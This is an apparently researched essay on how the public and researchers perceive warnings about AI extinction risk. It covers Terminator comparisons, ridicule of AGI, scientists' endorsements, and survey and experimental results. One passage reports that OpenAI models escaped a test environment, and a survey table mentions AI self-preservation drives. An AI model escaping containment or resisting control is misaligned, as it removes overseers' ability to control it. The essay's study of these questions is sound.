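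Brewer and colleagues interviewed people twice, which helps rule out the possibility that people's attitudes influenced what they watched, because an attitude formed in September cannot have affected viewing in March. A love of gadgets could still affect both what people watch and how their attitudes change over the following months.

The correlations also differ in direction. Young and Carpenter's heavy viewers disliked autonomous weapons, while in Riek and colleagues' survey the people who had seen the most robot films liked robots best. These attitudes are compatible, since someone can want a robot butler and oppose a robot soldier. But the second finding is evidence against the idea that frightening films simply make people afraid of machines.

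Comparing viewers with non-viewers may also miss much of the films' influence, because many people know the stories without having seen the films. The student in Budapest, for example, had never seen *The Terminator* but knew what happens in it. If nearly everyone knows the same story, viewers and non-viewers may hold similar views even if the story has greatly influenced both groups.

### A way to dismiss a warning

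In 2023 the cryptographer Matthew Green complained that the AI safety community was split between people with possibly addressable concerns about biased content and "people who saw Terminator too many times". Drezner, who quotes the remark, treats it as a serious question about why the debate is so narrow, but it also works as a put-down. Green implies that people who think AI could escape human control got the idea from a film, without addressing whether it could, and a listener can easily conclude that the idea is childish.

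Some evidence suggests that comparing a technology to fiction can make fears about it look silly and so help its supporters, even when campaigners intend the comparison to frighten people. Opponents of genetically modified crops popularized the word "Frankenfoods" to make the crops sound sinister, but one woman in Hughes and Kitzinger's focus groups said the word always made her laugh, because it suggested monster carrots chasing people down the street. Some participants did use Frankenstein to express real worry, especially about cloning.

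AGI proponents have little control over comparisons with science fiction, because journalists make them too. Carpenter notes in *Friday Nerd Blegging* that most of the science fiction in the debate on killer robots came from the media and independent bloggers, not from the campaign groups. News stories about a possible treaty carried pictures of the Terminator. In six months of British press coverage, Hughes and Kitzinger found references to fiction in 9% of articles about genetically modified crops, 13% of those about human genetics and 26% of those about nanotechnology.

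Nobody seems to have measured how pictures of film villains affect a researcher's credibility. Bingaman and colleagues asked how much people supported AI, so they could not tell whether the pictures made the warning about the end of humanity more or less believable. The pictures might make the warning more believable to readers they frighten and less believable to readers they amuse, in which case its average credibility would change little.

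Based on their interviews, Vicsek and Pinter suspect that people dismiss real concerns about AI because they resemble film plots, but they did not test this. The closest thing they observed was a "boomerang effect" in a few students, who found the films so negative that they became more positive about AI. Researchers could test the idea cheaply by randomly assigning people to see the same warning with a comparison to *The Terminator*, with a comparison to a nuclear accident or with no comparison, then asking how plausible the warning is and how competent its author seems.

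### Fiction as evidence

In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky also complained that more than half the time he tried to introduce the subject of advanced AI, people first asked whether he meant the *Terminator* films, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. In *Generalization From Fictional Evidence*, Nesov, Ravid and steven0461 define the fallacy as drawing conclusions about the real world from statements invented and selected for a work of fiction.

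Fiction writers choose events that make a good story. A film about a war with machines needs an enemy strong enough to be frightening but weak enough for the heroes to fight throughout. The *Terminator* films are therefore not evidence that machines will hate people or that people would have a chance against them. Likewise, the helpful android Data in *Star Trek* is not evidence that advanced AI will be safe.

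A claim's resemblance to fiction is also no evidence against it if writers choose events for their drama rather than their probability. Skynet would presumably have appeared in The Terminator in 1984 whether or not AI was going to be dangerous forty years later, so the likelihood ratio is about 1 and a listener's odds should not change.

Fiction is an unreliable guide to how a future technology will work, but a technology's appearance in fiction is not evidence that it is impossible. In *From the Earth to the Moon* (1865), Jules Verne launched three men towards the Moon from Florida, as NASA did a century later. But he fired them from a giant cannon, and the acceleration would have killed them.

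H. G. Wells wrote about a time machine in 1895 and about atomic bombs in 1914. Only the bombs became real, and a reader would have needed physics to predict that, because the style of the two books gave no indication. In March 1944, the magazine *Astounding Science Fiction* published a story about a uranium bomb while the US government was secretly building one. Someone who heard a rumour about the real bomb that spring might have laughed at it because it sounded like a story from the magazine.

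(Appel and colleagues also list Verne's submarine among the technologies that existed in fiction first. But a Confederate submarine sank a warship in 1864, several years before *Twenty Thousand Leagues Under the Seas*.)

A sceptic could rightly point out that most of what happens in science fiction never happens in reality, which is a good reason to doubt any detailed plot. But most detailed predictions fail, whether or not they resemble fiction. This justifies starting with a low estimate, which can then be raised or lowered based on other evidence. People also can't avoid the association with science fiction by picking a future that no writer has described, because writers have described nearly every future in which AI matters, including the pleasant ones.

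Green's remark is fair to people whose only reason for fearing AI is a film, because their fear is not evidence about AI. The remark does not answer people with other reasons, such as those in MIRI's statement, which argues from the way companies train AI. Researchers who grew up with these films may find such arguments more convincing than they should, and the way to find out is to check the arguments.

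Fiction about a technology can even be weak evidence that someone will try to build it, because stories sometimes inspire people to build what they describe. The physicist Leo Szilard read Wells's novel about atomic bombs in 1932 and thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next year. Appel and colleagues mention pioneers of flight and virtual reality who also took ideas from fiction. But this influence doesn't make a technology any more likely to behave as it does in the story.

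### The wrong dangers

Some critics say that film images draw attention to the wrong dangers. Vicsek and Pinter cite Bory and colleagues, who distinguish stories about superintelligence and war with machines from stories about existing AI systems. Bory and colleagues argue that the first kind is so popular that it may divert attention and resources from current problems. The disasters the Budapest students imagined were overwhelmingly of the first kind.

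This is weak evidence that science fiction distracts people from more ordinary concerns, because the interviewers had asked for a very negative future, which encourages apocalyptic answers. In Anthropic's survey, Americans' most common fears were about everyday matters such as jobs, so *The Terminator* has evidently not displaced them.

A better criticism is that films teach people to look for human motives in machines. Ortutay (2026) notes in *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* that companies have described agents as "going rogue", including the OpenAI models that escaped from a test environment in July. The computer scientist Vishal Misra objected that they "did exactly what they were trained to do" and that the security was extremely lax.

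Even if Misra is right, someone who expects a dangerous machine to hate humanity, as in the films, may overlook the danger of one that is only trying to finish a task. Yudkowsky and many of his critics could agree on this, although they disagree about how dangerous AI is.

### "Once the stuff of science fiction"

Journalists have begun to use the comparison with science fiction differently. In September 2026 Ortutay wrote that the idea of AI breaking away to pursue its own agenda was "looking increasingly plausible" to some researchers. She also reported Dario Amodei's warning that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet in as little as six to 12 months.

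On October 8, in an article for the Associated Press about its poll with NORC, Ortutay and Sanders wrote that the risk that AI could escape human control and hurt humanity was "once the stuff of science fiction" but was becoming a more pressing concern. Such comparisons usually suggest that people should not take these fears seriously, as Green's use of *The Terminator* did, but Ortutay and Sanders mention science fiction to show how much has changed.

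The phrase is a cliché, however, and journalists have applied it to many technologies. News agencies also sell the same article to many outlets, so one choice of words can look like a trend. The *Winnipeg Free Press*, for example, carried the article by Ortutay and Sanders. To find out whether usage has changed, researchers could count how often journalists dismiss AGI as science fiction and how often they write that it no longer is.

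Real incidents partly justify the change in tone. A model breaking out of a test environment shows that models can do that, but it doesn't make the other events in *The Terminator* more likely. Anyone who concludes from such an incident that the films were right is generalizing from fictional evidence.

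## Ridicule, respectability and the backing of eminent scientists

Ridicule is a social sanction that treats a claim as not worth answering. Unlike disagreement, it doesn't give the speaker a stated objection to reply to, and anyone who takes the claim seriously risks looking foolish too.

AI researchers used to ridicule colleagues who talked about AGI. Since 2023, some of the most honoured scientists in the field have backed claims that were once ridiculed, and governments and journalists have taken such claims more seriously. It is less clear that either the ridicule or the endorsements changed many minds among the general public.

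Ridicule also affects people who only watch it. Leslie Janes and James Olson (2000) showed students a video of one person making fun of another. These students then went along with other people's opinions more and feared failure more than students who had watched self-deprecating humor. A young researcher who sees an audience laugh at a colleague's talk on AGI may well choose another topic.

### When a claim sounds absurd

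People who laugh at a claim are usually making an absurdity judgement, which means they reject it because it sounds strange, without looking at the evidence. This is often sensible, because most strange claims are false and nobody has time to check them all. In 1775, for example, the French Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine designs for perpetual motion machines, none of which has ever worked.

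The same academy had made a worse mistake about a stone that villagers said had fallen from the sky in 1768. Three members, including the chemist Antoine Lavoisier, analysed the stone, which was a meteorite, and concluded that it was an earthly rock, probably one struck by lightning. Many scholars kept doubting such reports until 1803, when thousands of stones fell near the town of L'Aigle.

Dismissing a strange claim without examining it works well when the claim contradicts something people have tested thoroughly, as perpetual motion contradicts mechanics. It works badly when the claim is merely unfamiliar, as with reports of stones falling from the sky, which contradicted only what scholars expected. Dismissal is also riskier when a great deal depends on the answer and a first look would take little effort.

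No known law of nature rules out a machine with human abilities, and human brains show that matter can have them. The possibility of AGI therefore deserved serious consideration even when no machine came close to it. There was more reason to doubt the dates proponents gave for its arrival, because so many earlier predictions had been wrong.

### Eye-rolling at conferences

Shane Legg, who suggested the name AGI to Ben Goertzel, has often described how the field reacted. He said in an interview quoted in Will Douglas Heaven's *Are you feeling it?* (MIT Technology Review, 2025) that talking about AGI in the early 2000s "put you on the lunatic fringe". When he co-founded DeepMind in 2010, he met "an astonishing amount of eye-rolling at conferences". In 2022 he said on the company's podcast, *DeepMind*, that researchers would roll their eyes and walk away, and that some later applied to him for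 jobs.

Legg told TIME in 2023 that he brought up AGI with job applicants to see how they reacted, because many people found the subject "completely bonkers". He had long given even odds of human-level AI by 2028. He said Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared computer science's Turing Award for their work on neural networks, "thought I was pretty crazy". By 2023 both had changed their minds and expected human-level AI within five to 20 years.

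Most of the evidence about ridicule comes from the recollections of people who suffered it. Legg's interviews are also all one man's testimony, and early mockery makes a later success more impressive. Others do remember the same atmosphere. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told MIT Technology Review that AGI used to be a dirty word. Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers, had thought superintelligence was something "you definitely shouldn't mention if you want to be taken seriously in public". But nobody seems to have asked a representative group of researchers at the time whether they found AGI laughable.

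These stories are also about colleagues rather than the public. Zhang and Dafoe found that ordinary Americans expected high-level machine intelligence to arrive decades sooner than researchers did, so the public may never have found the idea as silly as researchers did. In Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), Legg says that some people outside technology ask him whether AI doesn't already have human intelligence.

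### Overpopulation on Mars

In 2015 Andrew Ng, who had founded Google Brain and was then chief scientist of the Chinese company Baidu, said that he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars, according to Jezebel's *The case against killer robots*. He said it might be a pressing problem in hundreds of years, but nobody could do anything productive about it yet. A year later he told a conference that he had no objection to a committee on the subject, "but I don't want to be on it" (Fortune, 2016). In *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, he complained that leaders were already misallocating resources "to address a phantom".

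The comparison is funny, but it is also an argument against spending effort on a problem too distant to study. That argument depends on how distant the problem is, and Ng offered little evidence for "hundreds of years" beyond the limits of AI systems at the time. The computer scientist Stuart Russell replied with his own Mars comparison, writing that AI companies were like people planning to move the human race there without considering what it would breathe. A decade later, nobody has landed on Mars, while AI has solved mathematical problems that nobody had been able to solve, so the two no longer look equally remote.

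Ng took AGI seriously as a goal. His letter *Artificial General Intelligence* calls it one of the grandest challenges of our time and recalls that he had helped to organize a workshop on human-level AI nearly 17 years earlier, when the subject was controversial. He did tell MIT Technology Review that he had thought talk of AI one day matching people was loony. He still thinks the danger is exaggerated, but he now expresses this as an ordinary disagreement that opponents can answer, rather than as a joke. *Written Statement of Andrew Ng*, addressed to a US Senate forum, refers to "vastly overhyped fears of catastrophe" about AI.

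### The engineer who believed a chatbot

In June 2022 the *Washington Post* reported that Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, believed that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient. He had asked it about its feelings and its fear of being switched off, and the answers convinced him. Gary Marcus called the claim "nonsense on stilts". Lemoine, who was also a priest, had told the newspaper he reached his conclusion as a priest rather than a scientist, which made him easy to ridicule. Google said the evidence didn't support his claim, put him on leave and later fired him. It cited breaches of its confidentiality rules, so the dismissal isn't clear evidence that Google punished him for his belief.

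Critics joked, but they also had a good argument. LaMDA had learned to continue text written by people, and people say they have feelings, so LaMDA would have said it had feelings whether or not it did. Lemoine had also asked leading questions.

His claim was about sentience, not AGI, and a machine could have one without the other. He was probably wrong about LaMDA, but whether a machine could be sentient was a reasonable question, and both AI researchers and the public took it seriously in the survey by Dreksler and colleagues two years later.

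### "The Rapture of the nerds"

"The Rapture of the nerds" is a name for the singularity, the idea that AI will improve itself so fast that human life changes completely. It refers to the Rapture, the moment in some Christian teaching when believers rise to heaven. The phrase is often credited to the novelist Ken MacLeod. But in *Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross* (Doctorow, Lebkowsky and Newcomb, 2012), an online discussion of the novel *The Rapture of the Nerds*, Stross recalls MacLeod saying that he got it from somewhere else. Stross calls himself "a skeptic, not a hater".

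The engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* was harsher about Ray Kurzweil's prediction that some people now alive will live indefinitely. First Things' *Singularity Watch* quotes the magazine's explanation of why a mere journalist should doubt this: "Because we all know it's wrong." The writer dismissed the prediction as absurd, but went on to criticize Kurzweil's extrapolations too.

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, makes the comparison much more carefully in *Apocalyptic AI* (2008). He finds three main elements in early Jewish and Christian beliefs about the end of the world. Believers feel alienated from the world as it is, long for a heavenly new one, and expect to enter it in purified bodies. All three recur in popular books by Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec. Both men write that the human body learns slowly and soon dies, that intelligent machines will make a far better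 world, and that people will join it by copying their minds into computers. Moravec also expected simulations to bring back the dead.

The parallel helps to explain why these ideas appealed to people who would never read a technical paper, and may also explain why they took this form in the West. Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, contrasts the West with Japan, where Shinto allows objects to have a spirit and priests have blessed factory robots. Geraci thought the promises were worth studying "whether or not they are plausible", because they shape public discussion.

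It is harder to draw a conclusion about AI from the parallel. Geraci does so in *Engineering Prophecies*, arguing that there is little reason to believe the latest apocalyptic vision because none has yet come true. But he concedes that a forecast based on measured progress in computing is more promising than one based on a vision in the night. The record of failed apocalypses is also less informative than it seems when the prediction is that everyone will die, because nobody would be left to record it if it had come true.

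The parallel with the Rapture, in which believers are saved, fits Kurzweil, who promises immortality, better than it fits MIRI, which predicts that believers will die along with everyone else.

Heaven compares belief in AGI to a conspiracy theory and to a religion, because believers explain away each missed deadline. When GPT-5 disappointed them, they moved their dates instead of doubting that AGI was attainable. David Krueger, an AI researcher who expects AGI in perhaps five years, told Heaven that this was "completely backwards", and that the article of faith was the belief that AGI won't come. Since either side can accuse the other of relying on faith, a better test is whether a believer says in advance what would count against the belief. Heaven describes an Arizona group whose members thought they were immortal and, when one of them died, decided that the person must have done something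 wrong. *AI 2027* gave figures that anyone could check, and its writers later reported that events were running behind those figures.

Someone who wants to live forever has a motive to believe in the singularity, but that motive, like the AI companies' financial interests, does not affect whether the claim is true.

### From the fringe to the Nobel Prize

Goertzel credits the change in AGI's reputation partly to a yearly conference he helped start in 2008 and partly to DeepMind, the first mainstream company to use the term. He also credits Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which presented Eliezer Yudkowsky's fears "in a very acceptable way". Bill Gates and Elon Musk read it.

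In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". Stephen Hawking and leading AI researchers signed it. The wording was mild enough for Yann LeCun, who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe near zero, to sign as well. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed the institute's much more demanding letter of March 2023, which asked laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

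On May 1, 2023, Hinton announced that he had left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. At the end of the month the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a "global priority", like pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, along with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In October 2024 Hinton shared the Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks.

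The backing of eminent scientists helps to answer ridicule, which assumes that no serious person believes the claim, but it is much less useful for answering an objection. Hinton's prize is evidence that he understands neural networks, but he also understood them when he misjudged the future of radiologists. His change of mind counts for more than his fame, because he gave up a view he had held for decades and had less to gain from the new one than a company founder would. Even so, LeCun disagrees with Hinton and Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with him for work on neural networks.

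### Whom the endorsements moved

Politicians changed their tone. On March 30, 2023, a reporter cited Yudkowsky's warning that everyone on Earth would die and asked the White House press secretary whether she agreed that this did not sound good. She and others in the room laughed, though they may have been laughing at the question rather than the warning. Two months later, after the Center for AI Safety's statement, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said that his government was looking at the matter "very carefully". That November he hosted a summit at which 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged that AI could do "catastrophic" harm. ChatGPT had also become a sensation in the same months, so the change was not due to the scientists alone.

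A similar change is hard to find in the polls. In Monmouth University's polls, the share of Americans worried that AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race rose from 44% in 2015 to 55% in early 2023, before that year's letters and Hinton's departure from Google. In YouGov's polls, concern about extinction fell between April 2023 and the end of 2024, a period that included Hinton's departure, the Center for AI Safety's statement and the Nobel Prize. The endorsements may have kept concern from falling further, but they evidently didn't cause a surge.

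One reason may be that few people noticed. The students in Hovland and Weiss's experiment were shown the trusted name, but most Americans can't name a living scientist.

Research on expert consensus suggests that even people who do notice would change their minds only a little. In a typical experiment, researchers tell some participants that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are warming the planet. Aart van Stekelenburg and colleagues (2022) combined 43 such experiments on contested science. The messages raised people's estimates of how far scientists agree by about half a standard deviation, but shifted their own beliefs about the facts by only 0.12 standard deviations. A later study in 27 countries found that messages about the climate consensus slightly increased belief in climate change but not support for public action.

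AI campaigners can't honestly use the same message, because there is no such consensus. The May 2023 statement had hundreds of signatories, but that doesn't show how many researchers would have refused to sign. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites a large survey in which roughly 40% of AI researchers put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10%. A listener could find that alarming, or take it as a sign that most experts aren't very worried.

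### What the experts disagree about

Severin Field ran his own survey on the reasons for the split. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a leading machine learning conference, and 111 answered. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives seven of them, with the share of all respondents who agreed and the average rating in each group. AGI here means AI that does scientific research better than the best human scientists.

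| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
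| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |

Field found that the answers clustered into two views: AI as a tool that people can control, and AI as an agent that they may not be able to control. The extremes are far apart, but opinion between them is less polarized than the public quarrel suggests. Of the respondents, 77% thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophe and 43% thought people generally overstate the risk, so at least 20% thought both.

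Many respondents had never studied the arguments. "Instrumental convergence", an idea central to the case for worry, is that AIs with very different goals would all tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. People who knew the term better were less likely to call the risks overstated, and Field concludes that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. But the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. The causation may also run the other way, because someone who finds the subject ridiculous has little reason to read about it.

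Field also had respondents read one of four passages, including a warning by Russell and a news article that didn't mention AGI. None of the passages clearly changed their views, but each had about 20 readers, so the survey could easily have missed a modest effect. The low response rate is a bigger problem, because people who care about AI safety were probably more likely to reply. At most ten of the respondents were safety researchers, so the averages for that group are rough.

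Lay people see this disagreement mostly as pairs of opposing experts. Derek Koehler (2016) told participants how many experts on a panel took each side of various questions. Some also read one comment from each side, and these participants were worse at telling near-unanimous panels from divided ones, although they had the same numbers. A television debate between Hinton and LeCun would presumably make viewers think experts are evenly split, whatever the true proportions are. It would also let them pick the expert whose conclusion they prefer.

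### Why people reject the 2023 statement

If ridicule were the public's main response, it should appear when people explain in their own words why they disagree. Rethink Priorities tested this in 2023. Its earlier survey had found that 59% of Americans agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement and 26% disagreed. It then showed the statement to 1,101 new American respondents, recruited online, and asked whether they agreed and why. One researcher sorted the answers of the 342 who disagreed into themes, and a second reviewed the sorting. An answer could count under several themes.

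| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will keep AI under control | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of harm, for example because it has no feelings | 5.0% |
| The idea is science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no body | 0.6% |

Only about ten people, fewer than 1% of the whole sample, mentioned science fiction. There was no separate category for calling the idea absurd. Some of those who simply asserted that AI won't cause extinction may have found the idea too silly to discuss, but even if all of them did, they and the science fiction group made up only about 8% of the sample.

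The most common reason, that other problems mattered more, may be partly due to the statement's wording, which put AI beside pandemics and nuclear war and so led people to rank them. Many respondents did, and others brought up climate change. Respondents younger than the median age were much more likely to give this reason (43% compared with 28%). People who gave it may still favour action on AI.

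Those who said that AI wasn't a threat yet were making Ng's argument about Mars, usually without his reasons for thinking the danger was distant. Many seemed to think that nobody needs to worry about AI until it can cause extinction. That answer has probably become less persuasive since 2023.

The study is limited because people often don't know why they hold an opinion and make up a reason when asked. They may also be politer to a researcher who is paying them than they would be among friends. The sample was young, with a median age of 30 among those who disagreed, and Rethink Priorities didn't weight it to match the population. Still, proponents who avoid talking about extinction for fear of sounding like science fiction are probably worrying about the wrong objection, since far more people said that other problems were more urgent than said that the idea sounded like science fiction.

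### "Doomer"

Ridicule now often comes as a label. Critics call people who fear AI "doomers", and some of those people call their opponents "accelerationists", a name that others adopt with pride. Field treats both words as signs that the debate has turned tribal.

The word "doomer" suggests that a person's view comes from a gloomy temperament, so critics can use it without showing where the argument is wrong. It also groups together people who disagree about the size of the risk. Yudkowsky has put the chance of catastrophe at 99.5%, while Evan Hubinger of Anthropic says only that it is above 10%. Both get the label, although a person who accepts Hubinger's figure thinks humanity will probably survive.

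Nobody seems to have tested how the word "doomer" affects an audience. The nearest evidence is about the label "conspiracy theory". In two experiments, Michael Wood (2016) described the same allegations to some participants as conspiracy theories and to others in more neutral terms. The label, which many people assume is enough to discredit an idea, didn't make the allegations any less believable. If "doomer" works the same way, it does little to change what listeners believe. It may still discourage people from speaking, as the eye-rolling did in Legg's field. Goertzel told Heaven that he had recently attended an event on telepathy and precognition. "That's where AGI was 20 years ago," he said. Ridicule is a poor guide to whether an idea is true, since people laughed at both AGI and telepathy, and the evidence for telepathy has not improved.

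## What happens when people hear the arguments

Hearing a warning about AI may make a person think extinction is more likely (persuasion), think less of the speaker (credibility), or plan to write to a politician (mobilization). Each effect can occur without the others. For example, someone may find the speaker hysterical and still become more worried, or accept the whole argument and do nothing.

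Most experiments on warnings about AI measure persuasion, usually a few minutes after people have read or watched something. Some measure what people say they would be willing to do, but none of those described below included a check a month later on whether anyone had done it.

### News stories, before and after

In December 2022 the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organization that campaigns to reduce such risks, showed news articles and videos about AI and extinction to 500 American and Dutch adults, in ten groups of 50. Before and after seeing them, participants ranked the events most likely to wipe out humanity in the next century and estimated the chance that AI would do it. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. The share of each group that moved AI up their list or added it ranged from 26% to 64%, depending on the item.

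Adding AI to the list is weak evidence of persuasion, because the video had just reminded people of that possible answer. The change in the estimate is more informative, but the study had no control group. Everyone saw a warning and then answered the same question again, so participants could easily guess which way the researchers hoped the number would move. Wilson, who argues for more public outreach on AI safety, ran a pilot study with the same problem. After reading a three-minute article on superintelligence, 52% of participants became moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks.

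In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory tested seven more items, each on 50 Americans.

| News item | Rise in average extinction estimate | Rise in average concern (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| *Time* (Yudkowsky) | 11 points | 1.3 |
| CNBC | 9 points | 1.3 |
| CNN | 9 points | 1.5 |
| *The Economist* | 8 points | 1.5 |
| Fox News video | 8 points | 0.7 |
| *Time* (Barten and Yampolskiy) | 4 points | 1.3 |
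| Fox News article | 4 points | 0.9 |

After reading *The Economist*, 52% of participants ranked AI higher than they had before, compared with about 30% of those who saw either Fox item. More than 80% of participants had some trust in *The Economist*, CNBC, CNN and *Time*, compared with 55% and 62% for the Fox items. The Observatory suggests that trusted outlets are more persuasive.

That may be true, but each outlet also ran a different story. The two *Time* articles had the same masthead, and their effects on the extinction estimate differed by 7 points, as much as any two items in the table. The Fox video did about as well as *The Economist* on that measure and worst of all on concern. To find out what the masthead contributes, researchers would have to print one article under several of them. (The Observatory at least did not flatter itself. Its director, Otto Barten, co-wrote one of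 the two items that raised the estimate least.)

### Smaller effects from shorter arguments

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* found that short written arguments barely changed people's estimates of the risk from AI. Its main poll asked 500 Americans how likely advanced AI was to make humanity extinct or largely powerless, showed each person one of eleven arguments, and asked again. One argument was a dummy, consisting only of the claim that AI might contribute a great deal to music production. The ten real arguments raised the average estimate by about 1.3 points. Across the poll, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it, and 65% didn't change it.

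The music argument raised estimates more than two of the real arguments did, and people rated it the third most compelling of the eleven. So people's ratings of how compelling an argument is may be a poor guide to whether it worked. The appeal to expert opinion did worst. One reader suggested that this was because it mentioned experts who put the chance of extinction at around 5%. The median participant had started at 11%, so the experts may have sounded reassuring.

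An earlier round listed counterarguments below each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while 7 raised them. AI Impacts calls the whole exercise "small and scrappy", and 40 people are too few to support firm conclusions. But people who hear about AI in ordinary life usually hear counterarguments too, and most experiments leave them out.

Tone matters as well. For a master's dissertation at Oxford, Johanna Roniger randomly divided 1,200 Americans into a control group and three groups that read different articles about catastrophic risks from AI. One article was frightening, one stressed promising efforts to reduce the risk, and one moved from fear to hope. The frightening article raised perceived risk the most. Of those who read it, 9% called the risk to humanity's existence extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group.

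The frightening article persuaded readers most, but they found it less credible than the others, though Roniger asked about the credibility of the article, not of its author. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI, with no significant difference between them. The frightening one increased support for a six-month pause in development the most. The frightening and hopeful articles both made people slightly more likely to say they would read or talk about the subject.

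Roniger warns that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses. She also used only one article for each tone, so something in the articles other than their tone may have caused the differences. Still, because her study had a control group, it gives better evidence than the Observatory's that a single article can raise people's estimate of the danger.

### The distraction hypothesis

Many critics object to warnings of extinction because they might draw attention away from the harms AI already causes, such as biased algorithms and misinformation. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, called on people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to the distraction hypothesis, attention to extinction makes people care less about these present harms.

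*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments on 10,800 people, with preregistered hypotheses. The first, in February 2024, used 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Participants read five headlines and opening passages about extinction, present harms or benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' reading would differ in subject but not in style.

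Extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not make people rate AI as less capable of causing present harms, and in the first experiment that rating rose by 0.18. People considered present harms more likely than catastrophe even after reading about extinction.

One contrary result came from the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference just missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests. The larger third experiment found a rise of 0.11, which could easily be due to chance. Averaging the two gives a drop of about 0.16, which would hardly matter even if it were real.

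These experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction does not make people indifferent to bias or job losses. But participants rated each danger separately, so they could be concerned about all of them at once. Governments and newspapers have to choose; a legislature, for example, can hold only so many hearings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction and notes that the finding does not show what happens to funding or regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

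*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines one institutional version of the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. In this version, the talk increases hype and investment, and the hype then draws effort away from present harms. The paper questions both steps, but accepts that technology executives could cause distraction by resisting regulation while promising to regulate themselves. Researchers could look for distraction by comparing the numbers of hearings, grants and enforcement cases before and after 2023, though so much else changed that year that the cause of any difference would be hard to isolate.

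### Which warnings people say they would act on

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children came out well ahead of those about existential risk.

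In this method, called maximum difference scaling, people pick the best and worst messages, so they can't rate everything highly. A message picked as best and worst equally often scores about zero. On average, the message about jobs scored highest of the six and the one about existential risk scored lowest. Existential risk came last or second to last in most demographic groups, although 18- to 24-year-olds ranked it fourth.

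Each respondent saw 60 messages, so each of the 18 appeared about 3,500 times across the survey. That is plenty of data to rank these messages, but not the themes, since each theme had only three messages. One odd sentence about an AI therapist lowered the score of the mental health theme, which was otherwise about zero. An unusually good or bad line about extinction could likewise have raised or lowered that theme's score.

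The method also measures only relative appeal, so the lowest-ranked message might still move people, and the highest-ranked might not move them enough to act. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but seldom connected their own employment with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. If that is typical, the winning theme may be better at getting people to agree than at getting them to take political action. Trippenbach and colleagues work for organizations that campaign or advise on campaigns, and they want the public to press for regulation. But they also want to reduce the risk of extinction, so they had no obvious reason to hope that the extinction message would come last.

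### An evening at Harvard

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, claims in its title that if anyone builds superhuman AI, everyone will die. On March 11, 2026, Soares spoke about the book at Harvard for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

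*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports survey results from an event attended by about 180 people, 89 of whom answered both before and afterwards. They estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power if companies proceeded largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from 50% before the event to 70% afterwards.

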